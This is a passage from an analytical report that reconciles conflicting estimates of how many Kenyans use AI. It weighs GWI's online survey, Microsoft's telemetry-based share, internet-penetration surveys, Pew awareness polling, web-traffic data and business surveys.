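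Microsoft's description of its method has also changed. In the first-quarter report, Microsoft says it adjusts its records for internet penetration, among other things, whereas Misra and colleagues' formula adjusts for access to devices and doesn't include internet penetration. The newer wording may be a loose summary of the same calculation, or Microsoft may have changed the calculation. The report still refers readers to the 2025 paper, and its figures for the first half of 2025 match that paper's.

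### Countries with a borrowed number

Unlike most African countries, Kenya has its own estimate, which is 7.83% in the 2025 paper and 7.8% in the later table. Misra and colleagues produce a separate figure only for countries with at least two million people and enough traffic in Microsoft's records. They pool the rest into regions and give every country in a region the same figure. Of the 147 economies, 36 have a regional figure, and 29 of those are in Africa.

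Nigeria is one of them. Its 8.7% for the first half of 2025 is the average for a group of 12 West African countries that also includes Ghana, Mali and Niger. All 12 still shared a single figure, 10.1%, in the first quarter of 2026. It is odd that the records were too thin for Nigeria, the most populous country in Africa, when Lesotho and the Gambia have their own estimates. Misra and colleagues attribute this to insufficient telemetry coverage but don't explain why the coverage was insufficient.

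We can therefore learn very little from comparing Kenya with Nigeria. GWI puts Kenya eight points ahead of Nigeria and Microsoft puts it slightly behind, but these results don't necessarily conflict, because Microsoft hasn't published a measurement of Nigeria. If the researchers simply pooled everyone's records, Nigeria may dominate the average, which may be fairly accurate for Nigeria but far too high for Niger. South Africa and Egypt have their own estimates, so Kenya's position behind them is more reliable.

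The same problem affects Citizen Digital's headline claim that Kenya leads East Africa. The article covered the second half of 2025, when Kenya's share was 8.1%. Rwanda had its own estimate of 6.3%, while Uganda, Tanzania, Ethiopia and five other countries had a single regional figure of 6.8%. Kenya was ahead of Rwanda and the average of the other eight, but any one of those eight could have had a higher share than Kenya without the table showing it.

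Combining regional figures with national data can also produce strange results. Misra and colleagues divide East Africa's shared figure by Uganda's own low internet penetration and get an AI use rate of 66% among Ugandans who are online, higher than in the United Arab Emirates.

Among the 17 African countries with their own estimates, Kenya ranks 15th, ahead of Zimbabwe and Rwanda. Income doesn't explain this low rank. In the paper's data, GDP per person is $1,952 in Kenya, $1,706 in Senegal and $1,331 in Zambia. But in early 2026, the AI User Share was 13.9% in Senegal and 13.1% in Zambia, both about one and a half times Kenya's.

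Kenyans may really use AI less than Zambians do, Kenya may have fewer Windows computers per person, or the 1.8 rule may have reduced Kenya's mobile factor but not Zambia's. Only the unpublished inputs would show which explanation is right.

### The limits the researchers admit

Misra and colleagues acknowledge the main weaknesses: the metric is biased towards desktop computers and people who use Microsoft products, and the assumptions behind the phone step "are difficult to validate". Microsoft repeats the caution in its first-quarter report, saying that "no single metric is perfect, and this one is no exception." Misra and colleagues suggest adding data from companies that track app use and web visits, such as Sensor Tower and Similarweb. This would improve the estimate for Kenya by replacing an assumption about phones with some evidence.

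Microsoft gives no margin of error, for Kenya or anywhere else. The table of invented totals above shows how far a result of this size can move when one assumption changes, so 8.7% is less precise than its decimal place suggests. Although Microsoft can't see phones, the figure can't be treated as a minimum, because the floor in the device scale and the small deduction for overlap both push the estimate up. The use of web traffic, the narrow list of products and possibly the 1.8 rule push it down. The downward errors are probably larger because Kenya depends so heavily on phones, but nobody has measured them.

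The method may also exaggerate how closely AI use follows wealth. Misra and colleagues report a correlation of 0.83 between countries' rankings on AI User Share and on GDP per person, where 1 would mean identical rankings. They treat this as a finding about how AI spreads, and it probably is in part. But the formula multiplies by computers per person, and richer countries have more of them, so the ranking would follow income to some extent even if Windows users everywhere were equally likely to use AI.

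### The case for the method

Microsoft's main argument for its estimate is that its researchers observe what people do instead of asking them about it. This is an advantage over GWI's survey, but only for the computer part of the estimate, because the phone part isn't based on observed AI use.

Misra and colleagues also stress that they cover whole populations, unlike a World Bank paper by Yan Liu and He Wang. That paper estimated AI use among internet users from website traffic, so it left out the roughly one-third of humanity without reliable internet access. It also ranked small places such as Brunei and Suriname at the top, which Misra and colleagues attribute to a few heavy users or to the difficulty of measuring traffic in tiny populations. Counting users instead of visits avoids this problem on computers, but it remains in the mobile factor, which is a ratio of traffic.

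The choice of denominator is sound for anyone interested in Kenya as a whole. Misra and colleagues leave out people over 64 partly because so few of them use AI. They cite a Pew Research Center survey, published in early 2024, which found that only 6% of Americans aged 65 and over had tried ChatGPT.

Another advantage is that the metric seems to respond quickly to real events. After DeepSeek released its chatbot in January 2025, the researchers' figure for China more than doubled within months. The researchers add that the phone step doesn't affect the trends they see on computers. If the mobile factor stays the same, Kenya's rise from 7.8% to 8.7% is a fair sign that more Kenyan computer users are turning to AI, even if both percentages are wrong. But a surge in Kenyans using a chatbot app on their phones would hardly show up.

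Misra and colleagues also checked their results against outside data. Their five leading countries all appear in the top 20 of other well-known AI rankings. But those rankings can't confirm a figure for Kenya, because some measure things like government readiness and several leave out most poor countries.

The more relevant check uses Google Trends, which shows how often people in each country search for a term. The researchers report that Sri Lanka, Peru, Nepal, Pakistan and Panama rank very high for interest in ChatGPT, and say this supports their finding that people in many developing countries are keen on AI. But their estimate of AI usage in Sri Lanka is 6.2%, which is lower than Kenya's and among the lowest in the table. It is still well below average when they count only Sri Lankans who are online. Kenya is not among the five countries they name, and they give no correlation across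 all 147. The link in their references shows searches from a single day, which would be weak evidence for a comparison if that is what they used.

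## Can both numbers be right?

The 97.5% and 8.7% figures have different denominators, so to compare them we need to know what share of Kenyans use the internet. Published estimates range from 35% to 57%, and the result changes considerably depending on which one we use.

### How many Kenyans are online

The Reuters Institute's *Kenya*, a country page from a journalism research centre at Oxford, also gives the country's internet penetration as 35%. The Reuters Institute (2026) takes its penetration figures from the ITU, the UN agency that also supplies the World Bank's data series *Internet users for Kenya*, whose figure for 2024 is 34.98%.

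All of these figures almost certainly come from one survey. Between March and May 2024, government interviewers collected its data from more than 25,000 households in all 47 counties. The Communications Authority of Kenya and the Kenya National Bureau of Statistics published the results in the *Analytical Report on ICT Based on the 2023/24 Kenya Housing Survey* (2025), which puts internet use at 35.0%.

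The World Bank's figures for the years before 2024 don't look like separate measurements either. They rise by the same proportion, 9.1%, every year from 2020 to 2024. Going back one more year at that rate gives 22.7% for 2019, which matches the figure in Radio Generation's *Urban youth lead Kenya's internet growth amid wide regional gaps*. Someone evidently filled in the years between the 2019 and 2024 results by assuming a constant growth rate.

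The housing survey covers everyone aged three and over, and half of all Kenyans are under 20. Few children use the internet, so including them lowers the average. We can estimate the share for the working-age population by combining the survey's results for each age group with the age structure in DataReportal's *Digital 2025* (2025), a profile of internet use in Kenya.

| Age | Share of Kenya's population | Share who use the internet |
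|---|---|---|
| 15–24 | about 21.5% | 46.6% |
| 25–34 | 15.6% | 59.3% |
| 35–44 | 11.7% | 47.1% |
| 45–54 | 7.5% | 40.4% |
| 55–64 | 4.5% | 31.2% |

These five groups make up about 60.8% of the population. Multiplying the two columns and adding the results shows that working-age internet users make up about 29.2% of the population. So roughly 48% of working-age Kenyans (29.2 / 60.8) were online in spring 2024.

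By coincidence, DataReportal also gives 48%, but as a share of people of all ages. That works out at 27.4 million people in January 2025, while the housing survey's 35.0% implies only about 18.5 million. DataReportal's percentage had not changed since January 2024, so its number of users had grown at the same rate as the population, 2.0%. This suggests that DataReportal was still using an older percentage from before the housing survey's results came out.

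The highest estimate of internet use is in the Communications Authority of Kenya's *Audience Measurement and Industry Trends Report* (2026). In its survey for April to June 2026, 57% of people aged 15 and over had used the internet in the past seven days. The share was 59% in the last quarter of 2025, when GWI was collecting its answers, and 60% in the quarter before that.

A question about the past seven days should produce a lower figure than one about internet use in general. Yet the housing survey's results imply that only about 46% of the same age group used the internet, a little over a year before the 60% figure. Some of the 14-point increase will be real growth, but it is large for a country where the long-run trend is about three points a year.

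The two surveys probably reached different kinds of people. In the audience survey, 79% of people in the North Eastern region were online in the spring of 2026, more than in Nairobi (75%). But Garissa, a county in the north-east, had one of the five lowest rates in the housing survey, at 16.5%, according to the Communications Authority of Kenya's *Urban-Rural Digital Divide Hinders ICT Uptake, Joint CA and KNBS Survey Shows*. The difference in age ranges can't explain this gap. The 57% may therefore be too high. The 48% is more than two years old and probably too low by now.

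Counts of subscriptions are much larger. Khusoko (2026) reported the regulator's totals for the last quarter of 2025, which included 62.0 million mobile data subscriptions in a country of about 58 million people. These are counts of SIM cards, and many Kenyans have more than one. The regulator also counted 48.7 million smartphones and more than 29 million feature phones, or about 78 million phones in all. That is the same as the total number of SIM cards, so a phone with two SIM cards was probably counted twice.

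Subscriptions can also rise without anyone new going online. In the first quarter of 2026 they grew by 7.4% to 84.1 million, or 157.7% of the population. The Communications Authority of Kenya's *Increased Adoption of Smartphones and Expansion of Mobile Network Infrastructure Drive surge* attributes this growth to phone companies' campaigns to win back customers. In the same quarter, the share of people online in the regulator's audience survey fell from 59% to 57%.

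Another figure could be mistaken for internet penetration. In the housing survey, 61.6% of households had at least one member who used the internet. That percentage includes a family of six even if only one teenager is online.

### Who is offline, and why

Most Kenyans live in the countryside, where 25.0% of people used the internet in the housing survey, compared with 56.6% in urban areas. Across counties, the share ranged from 64.7% in Nairobi to 9.1% in West Pokot. Internet use was 92.3% among people with higher education and 17.2% among those who had completed only primary school. Self-employed pastoralists were among the least connected workers, at 10.8%.

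Women are less likely than men to be online, and the difference may be growing. In the housing survey, 32.2% of women were online, compared with 37.8% of men. In the audience survey, the share of women online fell from 56% to 49% between the summer of 2025 and the spring of 2026, while the share of men stayed at about 66%. The small national decline over that period was therefore among women.

In the same survey, 7% of people in the lowest group on a scale of living standards had been online in the past week, compared with 93% in the highest group.

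Cost and lack of skills are bigger obstacles to getting online than network coverage. In *AI for Africa*, a report for the mobile industry association GSMA, Humeau (2024) describes mobile broadband coverage in Kenya as nearly universal and lists the high cost of phones and mobile data as a barrier, along with limited knowledge and skills. Stephen Isaboke, the government's principal secretary for broadcasting, gave a similar explanation. He said that 60% of people live within network range but stay offline because they lack digital skills and affordable devices (Monayo, 2026).

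Some Kenyans are between the two groups. In the housing survey, 11.3% of people used a mobile phone without owning one. Someone who borrows a phone might try a chatbot on it, but is unlikely to belong to an online survey panel.

### Taking the gap apart

The calculations here are our own, not GWI's or Microsoft's. They start from the ratio between the two headline figures:

97.5 / 8.7 ≈ 11.2

To compare the 97.5% and 8.7% figures, we first need to put them on the same population. Misra and colleagues estimated that 7.83% of Kenya's working-age population used AI in the first half of 2025, and 21.65% of people with internet access. They calculated the second percentage by dividing the first by the ITU's figure for internet penetration, which must therefore have been about 36% (7.83 / 21.65).

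If 36% of adults are online, 97.5% of those use AI, and nobody offline does, then about 35% of all adults use AI. Including offline adults therefore reduces the gap with Microsoft's 8.7% from a factor of about 11 to a factor of about four.

But the 36% includes children, and both AI figures are about adults. If we use our estimate of 48% for adults instead, GWI's result becomes 47% of adults. That is 5.4 times Microsoft's figure, so the more accurate percentage explains less of the gap than the 36% does.

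It also means the 21.65% is too high. Misra and colleagues divided a percentage of working-age people by a percentage of people of all ages, which exaggerates AI use wherever many children are offline. Dividing by 48% instead of 36% gives about 16% for Kenya.

This affects one of their main conclusions, that people in poorer countries mainly lack access to AI rather than interest in it. They based this on finding that an average of 23% of the connected population used AI in the 15 countries with the lowest internet penetration, compared with 20% in other countries. Children tend to make up a large share of the population in countries with low internet penetration, so the mismatch in ages could account for much of that three-point difference.

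GWI's definition of AI use includes AI embedded in other products, while Microsoft's is based on visits to 19 generative AI sites and apps. On the headline figures alone, both could still be right. If 48% of working-age Kenyans are online, Microsoft's 8.7% is equivalent to 18% of those online. The other 80% or so of GWI's respondents would then have encountered AI only in products such as search engines and office software.

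GWI's own earlier results rule this out. In its first ChatGPT table of 2025, 42.1% of online Kenyans had used ChatGPT in the past month, and in the next one 49.5% had. ChatGPT is a generative AI tool on Microsoft's list.

If 36% of adults are online, then 42.1% of online adults is about 15% of all adults. Microsoft's figure for roughly the same months is 7.8%, about half that. The table repeats both calculations with higher estimates of internet use.

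| Share of adults online | Adults who use any AI, from GWI's 97.5% | Ratio to Microsoft's 8.7% | Adults who use ChatGPT, from GWI's 42.1% | Ratio to Microsoft's 7.8% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 36% | 35.3% | 4.1 | 15.2% | 1.9 |
| 48% | 46.8% | 5.4 | 20.2% | 2.6 |
| 59% | 57.5% | 6.6 | 24.8% | 3.2 |
| 66% | 64.4% | 7.4 | 27.8% | 3.6 |

The 59% is the audience survey's result for the quarter when GWI asked about AI. The 66% comes from GWI's own total of about 22 million Kenyans, roughly two-thirds of everyone aged 16 to 64. That total includes smartphone owners who never go online, so 66% is a generous upper limit.

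The 97.5% figure is 11.2 times the 8.7% figure, and that gap is the product of three factors. Because 48% of adults are online, including people who are offline accounts for a factor of about 2.1. Counting only ChatGPT instead of any AI accounts for another 2.1, and a factor of 2.6 remains unexplained.

The remainder is probably larger than that. Microsoft's 7.8% covers ChatGPT and 18 other tools, so a fair comparison would add Kenyans who used only Gemini, Copilot or another chatbot to GWI's ChatGPT figure. Growth also accounts for part of the second factor, because GWI asked about ChatGPT in early 2025 and about AI in general at the end of the year.

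A rough check that avoids this difference in dates uses Kemp's world estimates of 4.02 billion adult users of any AI and 2.42 billion users of generative AI. The second figure is 60% of the first. If the same proportion held in Kenya, about 59% of online adults would have used a generative AI tool in late 2025. With 48% of adults online, that is 28% of all adults, or 3.2 times Microsoft's figure. Kenya's proportion may differ from the world's, but the result is in the same range as the ChatGPT comparison.

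No plausible rate of internet use explains the gap. Only about 19% of Kenyan adults could be online if 42.1% of online adults equaled 7.8% of all adults, and even the housing survey's figure for all ages is almost twice that. The time periods don't explain the gap either, because Microsoft's are longer, which should make its figure higher. At least one of the estimates must be far off, and possibly both are.

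### The same comparison in other countries

The two sources' figures are much closer in some other countries, and higher internet use there explains only part of that. In the United Arab Emirates, Britain and the United States, nearly everyone is online, so GWI's figures are directly comparable with Microsoft's first-quarter estimates. For Kenya and Indonesia, the table shows Microsoft's estimates as a share of the connected population. Indonesia's estimate dates from the first half of 2025, while Kenya's is the newer 8.7% divided by the 36% of Kenyans who are online.

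| | GWI: online adults who use any AI | Microsoft: people who use generative AI | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| United Arab Emirates | 94.2% | 70.1% | 1.3 |
| United Kingdom | 62.8% | 42.2% | 1.5 |
| United States | 71.5% | 31.3% | 2.3 |
| Kenya | 97.5% | about 24% | 4.1 |
| Indonesia | 93.6% | about 16% | 5.9 |

The ratios are highest in the two countries where people mostly go online by phone, Indonesia and Kenya. The older Microsoft figure somewhat inflates Indonesia's ratio, which is about 5 if AI use there has since grown at the average rate for the Global South. Kenya's is too low because of the problem with children, and using 48% raises it to 5.4. The two ratios are therefore about the same.

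The three richer countries also show how much the sources can differ when internet access is hardly an issue. GWI's broader definition should put every ratio above 1. But the ratio for the United States is more than 1.5 times Britain's, and neither low internet use nor a shortage of computers can explain that. Kenya's ratio of 5.4 is 2.3 to 4 times the ratios for these three countries, which suggests an unexplained factor about as large as the one from the ChatGPT figures.

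China, like Kenya and Indonesia, has a large gap between the two figures. GWI's figure is 86.4%, which is 5.2 times the 16.7% that Misra and colleagues estimate for the connected population, though they warn that Microsoft's records for China are incomplete.

### Does Microsoft miss phones, or do panels overstate use?

The remaining gap has two obvious explanations. Microsoft may be missing a lot of AI use on phones, or GWI's panel members may use AI, or say they use it, far more than other people online.

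Figures on devices support the idea that Microsoft misses phone use. In the audience survey for the spring of 2026, 98.9% of Kenyan internet users went online with a smartphone, 5.8% with a laptop and 0.6% with a desktop computer. The housing survey found more computer use. Weighting its results by age as before, we estimate that about 16% of working-age Kenyans used a computer or tablet in 2024. Even by that estimate, about two-thirds of working-age internet users used neither, so they would hardly appear in Microsoft's records.

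Figures from China offer some outside evidence of a possible undercount. Misra and colleagues estimated that China had more than 195 million AI users in mid-2025, while the official Chinese count of generative AI users that December was about 610 million. Six months of growth, users under 15 and assistants built into phones will explain part of this threefold difference, but a serious undercount could explain some of the rest. Microsoft's records are unusually thin in China, so any undercount in Kenya could be smaller.

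The Reuters Institute's survey of Kenyans about the news supports the other explanation. It is also conducted online, and the institute warns that its respondents are richer, younger, better educated and more urban than the population. The institute limits the survey to people aged 18 to 50 and describes the results as representative of "younger English-speakers". Respondents could answer in Swahili, but most chose English.

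By contrast, only 11% of Kenyan radio listeners tune in to English-language stations, while 61% listen in Swahili, according to the Communications Authority of Kenya. Even in the group with the highest living standards, the share for English is 17%. Listening habits are an imperfect guide to reading ability, and internet users will know more English than radio listeners do. Still, the difference suggests that GWI's English-only questionnaire could put off many online Kenyans.

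The cross-country table can't distinguish between the two explanations, because both predict the same pattern. Microsoft's data captures the smallest share of AI use in countries where people rely on phones, and those are often also the countries where panel members differ most from the average internet user.

Both figures could easily be wrong at once. Suppose that 30% of online Kenyans really used ChatGPT in early 2025 and that 48% of adults were online, so that about 14% of all adults used it. GWI's figure would then be 1.4 times too high, and Microsoft's would be a little over half the true share. Neither error would be extraordinary, but together they would explain the whole remaining factor of 2.6.

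The explanations predict different results from other kinds of evidence. If GWI is right about ChatGPT and Microsoft has missed people who use it on their phones, about 20% of working-age Kenyans, or 7 million people, were using ChatGPT each month in early 2025. An in-person survey of randomly chosen homes would have found about the same share, and records from phone apps would show far more Kenyan users than Windows records do.

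If Microsoft is right and the panels are unusual, at most 2.7 million Kenyans were using any of the 19 tools. The same interviewers would have found fewer than one person in twelve using them, and about one in six among people who were online.

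## What do other surveys and usage data show about Kenya?

An in-person survey of AI use in randomly chosen homes would help to separate the two explanations. Pew Research Center, a nonpartisan American polling organisation, came close to running one early in 2025, but its interviewers across Kenya asked people what they had heard about AI, not whether they used it. *How People Around the World View AI* (Poushter, Fagan and Corichi, 2025) compares the Kenyan answers with those from 24 other countries.

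### Half of Kenyan adults had heard nothing about AI

Gallup, another polling company, did the fieldwork between 22 February and 15 March 2025. According to Pew Research Center's *Country-Specific Methodology* (2025), the sample came from 105 villages and neighbourhoods, spread across provinces and across urban and rural areas. A computer randomly chose one person aged 18 or over in each household, and interviewers tried up to three times to reach that person. They completed 1,049 interviews, in English or Swahili. People could take part without a phone, an internet connection or a panel membership.

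The interviewers described AI as something designed to learn tasks that people usually do, such as recognising speech or pictures. They then asked whether the person had heard or read a lot, a little or nothing at all about it.

| | A lot | A little | Nothing at all | Don't know or refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kenya | 12% | 36% | 49% | 4% |
| India | 14% | 32% | 35% | 19% |
| Nigeria | 17% | 44% | 32% | 6% |
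| Indonesia | 18% | 36% | 43% | 3% |
| South Africa | 30% | 31% | 34% | 6% |
| United States | 47% | 48% | 5% | 0% |

Of the 25 countries, Kenya had the smallest share of adults who had heard a lot about AI and the largest share who had heard nothing. Kenya and India were the only countries where fewer than half had heard at least a little, and almost a fifth of people in India gave no answer. Some rows add up to slightly more or less than 100% because of rounding.

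The margin of error for Kenya is 4.7 points, so the share who had heard at least a little could be from about 43% to 53%. A simple random sample of this size would have a margin of 3 points, but people in the same village tend to give similar answers, and weighting also reduces precision. Pew estimates that together these effects multiply the variance by 2.44, which makes the 1,049 interviews about as informative as 430 independent ones. Pew also left out places with very few residents. People there have probably heard less about AI, so the true share may be slightly lower.

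Young Kenyans had heard only a little more about AI than older ones. In early 2025, 14% of those aged 18 to 34 had heard a lot about it, compared with 10% of those aged 35 to 49 and 7% of those aged 50 and over. About six in seven adults under 35 had heard little or nothing about AI, although Kanali cites analysts who attribute Kenya's place at the top of the ChatGPT ranking to its young, tech-savvy population.

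### What awareness says about use

People can't knowingly use something they have never heard of, so Pew's 48% is a rough upper limit on the share of Kenyan adults who knowingly used AI in early 2025. Microsoft's figure for the first half of that year, 7.8%, is far below that limit.

GWI's ChatGPT figure from the same months, equivalent to about 20% of all adults, can also be reconciled with Pew's survey, though less easily. Only 12% told Pew they had heard a lot about AI, so even if all of them used ChatGPT, two in five ChatGPT users would have heard only a little about AI, or nothing. That is possible, since a student can use ChatGPT for an essay every week and still feel poorly informed about AI.

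American results give some idea of how awareness relates to use. Poushter and colleagues link to another Pew survey from 2025, in which 34% of American adults had used ChatGPT and 47% had heard a lot about AI. If the ratio of use to awareness were the same in Kenya, about 9% of Kenyan adults would have tried ChatGPT. This is close to Microsoft's figure, but it is weak evidence because the ratio could be quite different in a younger country where people rely on phones.

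The 97.5% is harder to compare with Pew's result. If 48% of adults were online, 97.5% of them would be 47% of all adults, or nearly everyone who had heard of AI when Pew asked. If 59% were online, the regulator's figure for late 2025, there would be more AI users than people who had heard of AI in Pew's survey. But GWI collected its answers more than six months after Pew, and awareness was probably rising quickly.

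Actual use could exceed Pew's ceiling because people can use AI embedded in other products without knowing it. But this helps explain GWI's figure only if respondents reported that use, which they might have done if GWI showed them a list of familiar products.

Pew ranks the countries more like Microsoft does than like GWI does. GWI put Kenya about eight points ahead of both Nigeria and South Africa. In Pew's survey, 61% of adults in each of those countries had heard at least a little about AI, 13 points more than in Kenya, and sampling error is unlikely to explain the gap. Pew's and GWI's results could still be compatible if awareness in Kenya is concentrated among people who are online. In every country Pew surveyed, people who were online almost constantly were more likely than others to have heard a lot about AI.

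Pew also found a correlation of 0.81 between a country's GDP per person and the share of its adults who had heard a lot about AI. Misra and colleagues found a similar link between wealth and AI use, though one could object that their formula counts computers. Pew's question doesn't involve computers, so its result makes the general pattern more believable, but it can't confirm the 8.7% figure for Kenya.

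### Two Kenyan surveys with looser definitions

GeoPoll, a research company, found in a phone survey that 32% of Kenyans were aware of AI. It describes the sample as nationally representative, but a phone survey misses people without phones, who have probably heard less about AI. We would therefore expect GeoPoll's figure to be higher than Pew's, but it is lower. The surveys may date from different times, and "a little" was an easy answer for Pew's respondents to give just after an interviewer had explained what AI is. GeoPoll's public summary gives no date, sample size or question wording, so the 32% is little more than a second sign that many Kenyans hadn't heard of AI.

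The Media Council of Kenya, which regulates journalism, got a much higher number when it asked a different kind of question. According to Radio Generation's *MCK poll*, 61% of respondents had used "AI-powered media platforms". Khusoko reports that the council surveyed 3,774 people in all 47 counties between 15 and 23 April 2026. Of these, 59% knew that media organisations use AI in production, and 63% could not identify AI-generated content.

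That last figure depends on a very broad definition of use. It is slightly higher than the share who knew that the media use AI, and higher than the 57% of people aged 15 and over who had been online in the past week, according to the regulator's survey for the same quarter. A social media app that uses AI to choose posts might well count as an AI-powered platform. By that definition, nearly every Kenyan internet user would be an AI user, which is what GWI found.

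The 63% also suggests that many Kenyans don't notice some of the AI they come across, which would lower self-reported use.

The Reuters Institute's 2026 survey of Kenyan news habits doesn't provide an independent check. Its country page gives no figure for AI use, and its mainly English-speaking online respondents are probably much like the people GWI reaches.

### Visits to ChatGPT's website

Web traffic data can show use without surveying people or relying on Windows computers. *Who on Earth Is Using Generative AI* (Liu, Huang and Wang, 2025), a World Bank working paper, uses data from Semrush, a company that estimates website visits from panels of web users, tracking codes and server logs. The paper divides each country's monthly ChatGPT visitors by its internet users, a denominator similar to GWI's.

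In April 2025, 24% of internet users in high-income countries visited ChatGPT. The share was 5.8% in upper-middle-income countries, 4.7% in lower-middle-income countries, which include Kenya, and 0.7% in low-income countries. If Kenya matched the average for its group, about 900,000 Kenyans were using ChatGPT's website, or between 2% and 3% of the working-age population. That would be about a third of Microsoft's estimate for all 19 tools. But the group's average depends heavily on India because of its size, and Kenya's share could be well above that average.

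The paper's country tables put an upper limit on Kenya's ChatGPT visits. Kenya is not among the 30 economies that sent the most visits, so it must have sent fewer than Chile, which ranked 30th with 35.9 million in April 2025, or 0.8% of the world total.

GWI's result from the same period implies about 7 million Kenyan users. ChatGPT users in lower-middle-income countries visited it 8.2 times a month on average. At that rate, 7 million Kenyans would have made about 57 million visits a month, roughly as many as Taiwan, which ranked 22nd. Their total would have been below Chile's only if they averaged no more than about five visits each a month.

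Israel's GWI score, 41.4%, was almost the same as Kenya's. Liu and colleagues estimate from web traffic that 37.1% of Israeli internet users visited ChatGPT, which is close to the survey figure. The two figures seem to be much further apart for Kenya, perhaps because Kenyans use the ChatGPT app more and the website less, because they visit less often, or because GWI's Kenyan panel is less typical than its Israeli one.

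The first of these is plausible, since almost all Kenyan internet users go online by smartphone. Semrush counts visits from phone browsers, so reliance on phones is less of a problem in its data than in Microsoft's, but it only partly captures activity inside apps. Liu and colleagues also warn that their data miss AI embedded in other services, and that VPNs, which disguise a user's location, can distort national totals. They deliberately exclude general platforms with AI features, such as Bing.

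The two sources also rank countries differently. In the traffic data, the 15 countries with the highest share of internet users on ChatGPT are all high-income, with Singapore first at 75%. Kenya ranked first in GWI's survey from about the same time.

Another traffic figure seems to support Kenya's high ranking, but it can't be reconciled with the World Bank paper. Kanali reported that the July 2025 edition of the Digital report put Kenya third in the world for visits to ChatGPT's website, behind the United States and India, with 4.81% of the total. In the World Bank paper, Brazil is third with 5.3% and Kenya has less than 0.8%.

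The 4.81% figure is also hard to believe. Liu and colleagues count 4.46 billion visits for April 2025, and 4.81% of that is about 214 million. That would average nearly eight visits a month for each of Kenya's 27.4 million internet users (the higher of the two estimates for early 2025), including those who never use ChatGPT. Singapore, which leads the World Bank table, had 5.7.

### The AI companies' own records

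ChatGPT's maker, OpenAI, could answer much of the question from its own records, which should include messages sent from the phone app. It first published country data in August 2026, with *From asking to doing*. The data cover the kinds of account that individuals usually manage and exclude those run by organisations.

OpenAI's *Signals individual data* (2026) ranks countries by messages per person, not by the share of people who use ChatGPT. Two countries would tie if half the people in one sent two messages a day each and 5% of the people in the other sent 20 each. A country's rank therefore can't be converted into a percentage of users to compare with 97.5% or 8.7%.

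OpenAI reports that use grew faster in parts of Africa, Latin America and Oceania than elsewhere in the second quarter of 2026, and it names Peru, Uruguay and Costa Rica as the biggest climbers. Microsoft estimates that use in Kenya has grown more slowly than in the world as a whole. OpenAI's statement about parts of Africa is too general to support or contradict that estimate.

Anthropic, the maker of the chatbot Claude, publishes a measure that takes account of population. In September 2025, Anthropic's *Economic Index* introduced an AI Usage Index for more than 150 countries:

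AI Usage Index = country's share of all Claude use / country's share of the world's working-age population

A score of 1 means that a country uses Claude as much as its population would suggest. Singapore scored 4.6 and Canada 2.9, while Nigeria scored 0.2, a fifth of what its population would suggest. GWI found that 89.4% of online adults in Nigeria used AI, so a country can score nearly 90% in that survey and still account for very little use of a particular tool.

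But Claude usage is a narrow basis for comparison. Claude had about 2% as many website visits as ChatGPT in April 2025 in Liu and colleagues' data, and a country could easily have many ChatGPT users and hardly any Claude users.

### Surveys of firms

Several reports describe Kenya as a leader in AI based on surveys of its companies. These surveys count organisations rather than people, so their percentages can't be compared with GWI's or Microsoft's. A bank with 2,000 employees may count as an adopter because it has one automated customer-service assistant, even if most of its staff never use an AI tool. A firm may also report no AI use when one of its clerks uses ChatGPT on a private phone. Self-employed farmers and traders are unlikely to appear in these surveys.

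The most favourable result comes from Zoho, which sells business software and so has an interest in showing that firms are adopting AI. Its study, carried out by Arion Research, found that more than 35% of Kenyan organisations had "advanced or widespread" AI, the highest rate among the African markets surveyed, according to iAfrica. *AI adoption in Kenya* (Wanyoike, 2025) describes what appears to be the same survey. It reports that 301 business professionals responded, that 35.2% of organisations were at the advanced level, and that 96% had at least begun to use AI.

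The 96% does not support GWI's 97.5%, even though the two figures are close. It includes organisations that had only just started using AI, and 301 professionals willing to answer questions about AI are unlikely to represent all Kenyan businesses.

KPMG, whose services include advising companies on technology, got a lower figure. In its global survey, 26% of Kenyan firms said they had fully adopted AI, and nearly seven in ten hoped to do so by the end of 2026, according to Switch TV's *AI Promises Rise in Kenya, but Many Firms Lack Skills to Deliver*. KPMG surveyed more than 2,500 senior executives in 27 countries and territories. If it divided them evenly among those places, fewer than 100 were Kenyan, and the 26% would have a margin of error of about nine points even if the sample were random.

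iAfrica later wrote that 68% of firms were "expected to fully adopt" AI by the end of 2026, without naming a source. This is probably the KPMG result, with executives' hopes restated as something closer to a forecast. Executives' plans for their own companies are a poor guide to what those companies will manage within a year.

A yes-or-no count of adopters can miss differences in how much AI is used, as in Kenya's news industry. Nation Media Group, the largest media company in East Africa, introduced a formal AI policy in 2026. The Reuters Institute says Kenyan newsrooms are experimenting with AI to produce content, manage social media and study their audiences, but that limited resources and worries about accuracy, ethics and jobs have made adoption uneven.

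Misra and colleagues make the same objection to business surveys worldwide. They cite a 2025 McKinsey survey in which 78% of companies used AI in at least one part of their business, and point out that it doesn't measure how many individuals use AI.

### The measures side by side

The table is ordered from the broadest measure of contact with AI to the narrowest. It leaves out firms, and also the OpenAI and Anthropic rankings, which don't measure the share of people who use AI.

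| Source | What counted | Who | Result | What it supports |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poushter and colleagues | Having heard at least a little about AI | All adults, early 2025 | 48% | A limit of about half on knowing use in the whole country at that time |
| GeoPoll | Being aware of AI | Kenyans reached by phone, undated | 32% | A low rate in the whole country, but weakly |
| Radio Generation, on the Media Council's survey | Having used "AI-powered media platforms" | People in all 47 counties, April 2026 | 61% | A high rate among people online, on a very broad definition |
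| GWI, reported by ITWeb Africa | Using any AI tool in the past month | Online adults, late 2025 | 97.5% | A high rate among people online |
| Microsoft | Using any of 19 generative AI tools | Working-age population, early 2026 | 8.7% | A low rate in the whole country |
| GWI, reported by Kanali | Using ChatGPT in the past month | Online adults, early 2025 | 42.1% | A fairly high rate among people online |
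| Liu and colleagues | Visiting ChatGPT's website in a month | Internet users in all lower-middle-income countries, April 2025 | 4.7% | A low rate even among people online, if Kenya is typical of the group |

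## What do Kenyans use AI for, and what has it changed for them?

Kenyans use AI to study, to write and code at work, to get business ideas and, to a surprising extent, to talk through personal problems. Most of the evidence comes from young, educated people who spend a lot of time online. There is much less evidence about what Kenyans gain from using AI. In one experiment, an AI adviser made no detectable difference to the average small business and seems to have harmed the weaker ones. In another, an AI tool improved clinicians' notes and treatment plans, but researchers couldn't show that patients recovered better.

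### Studying, working and asking for advice

GWI's published figures on why people use AI are worldwide, and Kenyans' reasons may differ. Kemp reports that 58.8% of AI users across the 54 markets use it to find information, 37.8% to get advice on problems, 37.0% to learn or improve skills, and 26.5% for entertainment. Respondents chose from nine reasons and picked 3.1 on average.

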